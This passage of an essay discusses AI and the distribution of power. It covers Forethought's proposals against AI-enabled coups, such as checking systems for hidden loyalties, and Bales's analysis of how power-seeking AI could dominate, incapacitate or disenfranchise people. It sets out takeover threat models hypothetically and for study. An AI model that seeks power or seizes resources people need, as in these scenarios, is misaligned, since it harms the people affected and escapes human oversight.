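AI could also make coups harder. A soldier may obey an illegal order for fear of prison, but a machine built to refuse such orders wouldn't have that fear. Forethought recommends building systems that follow the law, checking them for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It thinks these measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. But someone would have to enforce them against the head of state, one of the people they are meant to restrain.

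### Whether people lose what AI systems gain

People don't always lose power when AI gains it, though these arguments can make it look that way. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that it depends on the kind of power. If one agent has illegitimate power over another, the second is worse off by definition. But several people can gain power to do things at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and so can do more, and her patients can do more too.

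Bales uses this distinction to criticise a quick argument for disaster. It starts from the claim that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and concludes that people will lose power. But the claim is about power to do things, while the conclusion follows directly only for power over people. Anyone who makes the argument has to explain how the first would lead to the second, or how it would harm people in some other way. Bales assumes that AI systems will gain a lot of power and won't care about human welfare, then examines three ways in which people might suffer:

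| Form of disempowerment | What people lose | What would make it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control | AI systems want human labour or fear human interference, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life | AI systems have goals without limits and take resources that people need |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over how civilisation develops | AI systems have goals without limits and control most resources |

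The conditions for domination may be hard to meet. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one might not need their labour or be threatened by their anger. Domination is most likely between these extremes, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", but he isn't sure this zone exists. Even a system within it might pay people instead of using force, because force would give them a reason to fight back, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

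Very strong systems could still incapacitate people without controlling them. A system that wanted as much land and energy as possible might take the resources people need to live, much as a builder destroys an anthill without wanting anything from the ants. The system would need a goal it can never fully satisfy, and Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop such goals. He finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong given Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

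Bales sets aside cases in which people use AI to seize power, or in which people lose control without any AI seizing it, but his three categories also help distinguish these cases. After an AI-enabled coup, the ruler would dominate everyone else, while the AI systems she used might have no power of their own. Gradual disempowerment could disenfranchise people long before it incapacitated them. They might live comfortably for years on what automated firms produced, with better medicine than anyone has today, and not notice how little influence they had until they tried to change something.
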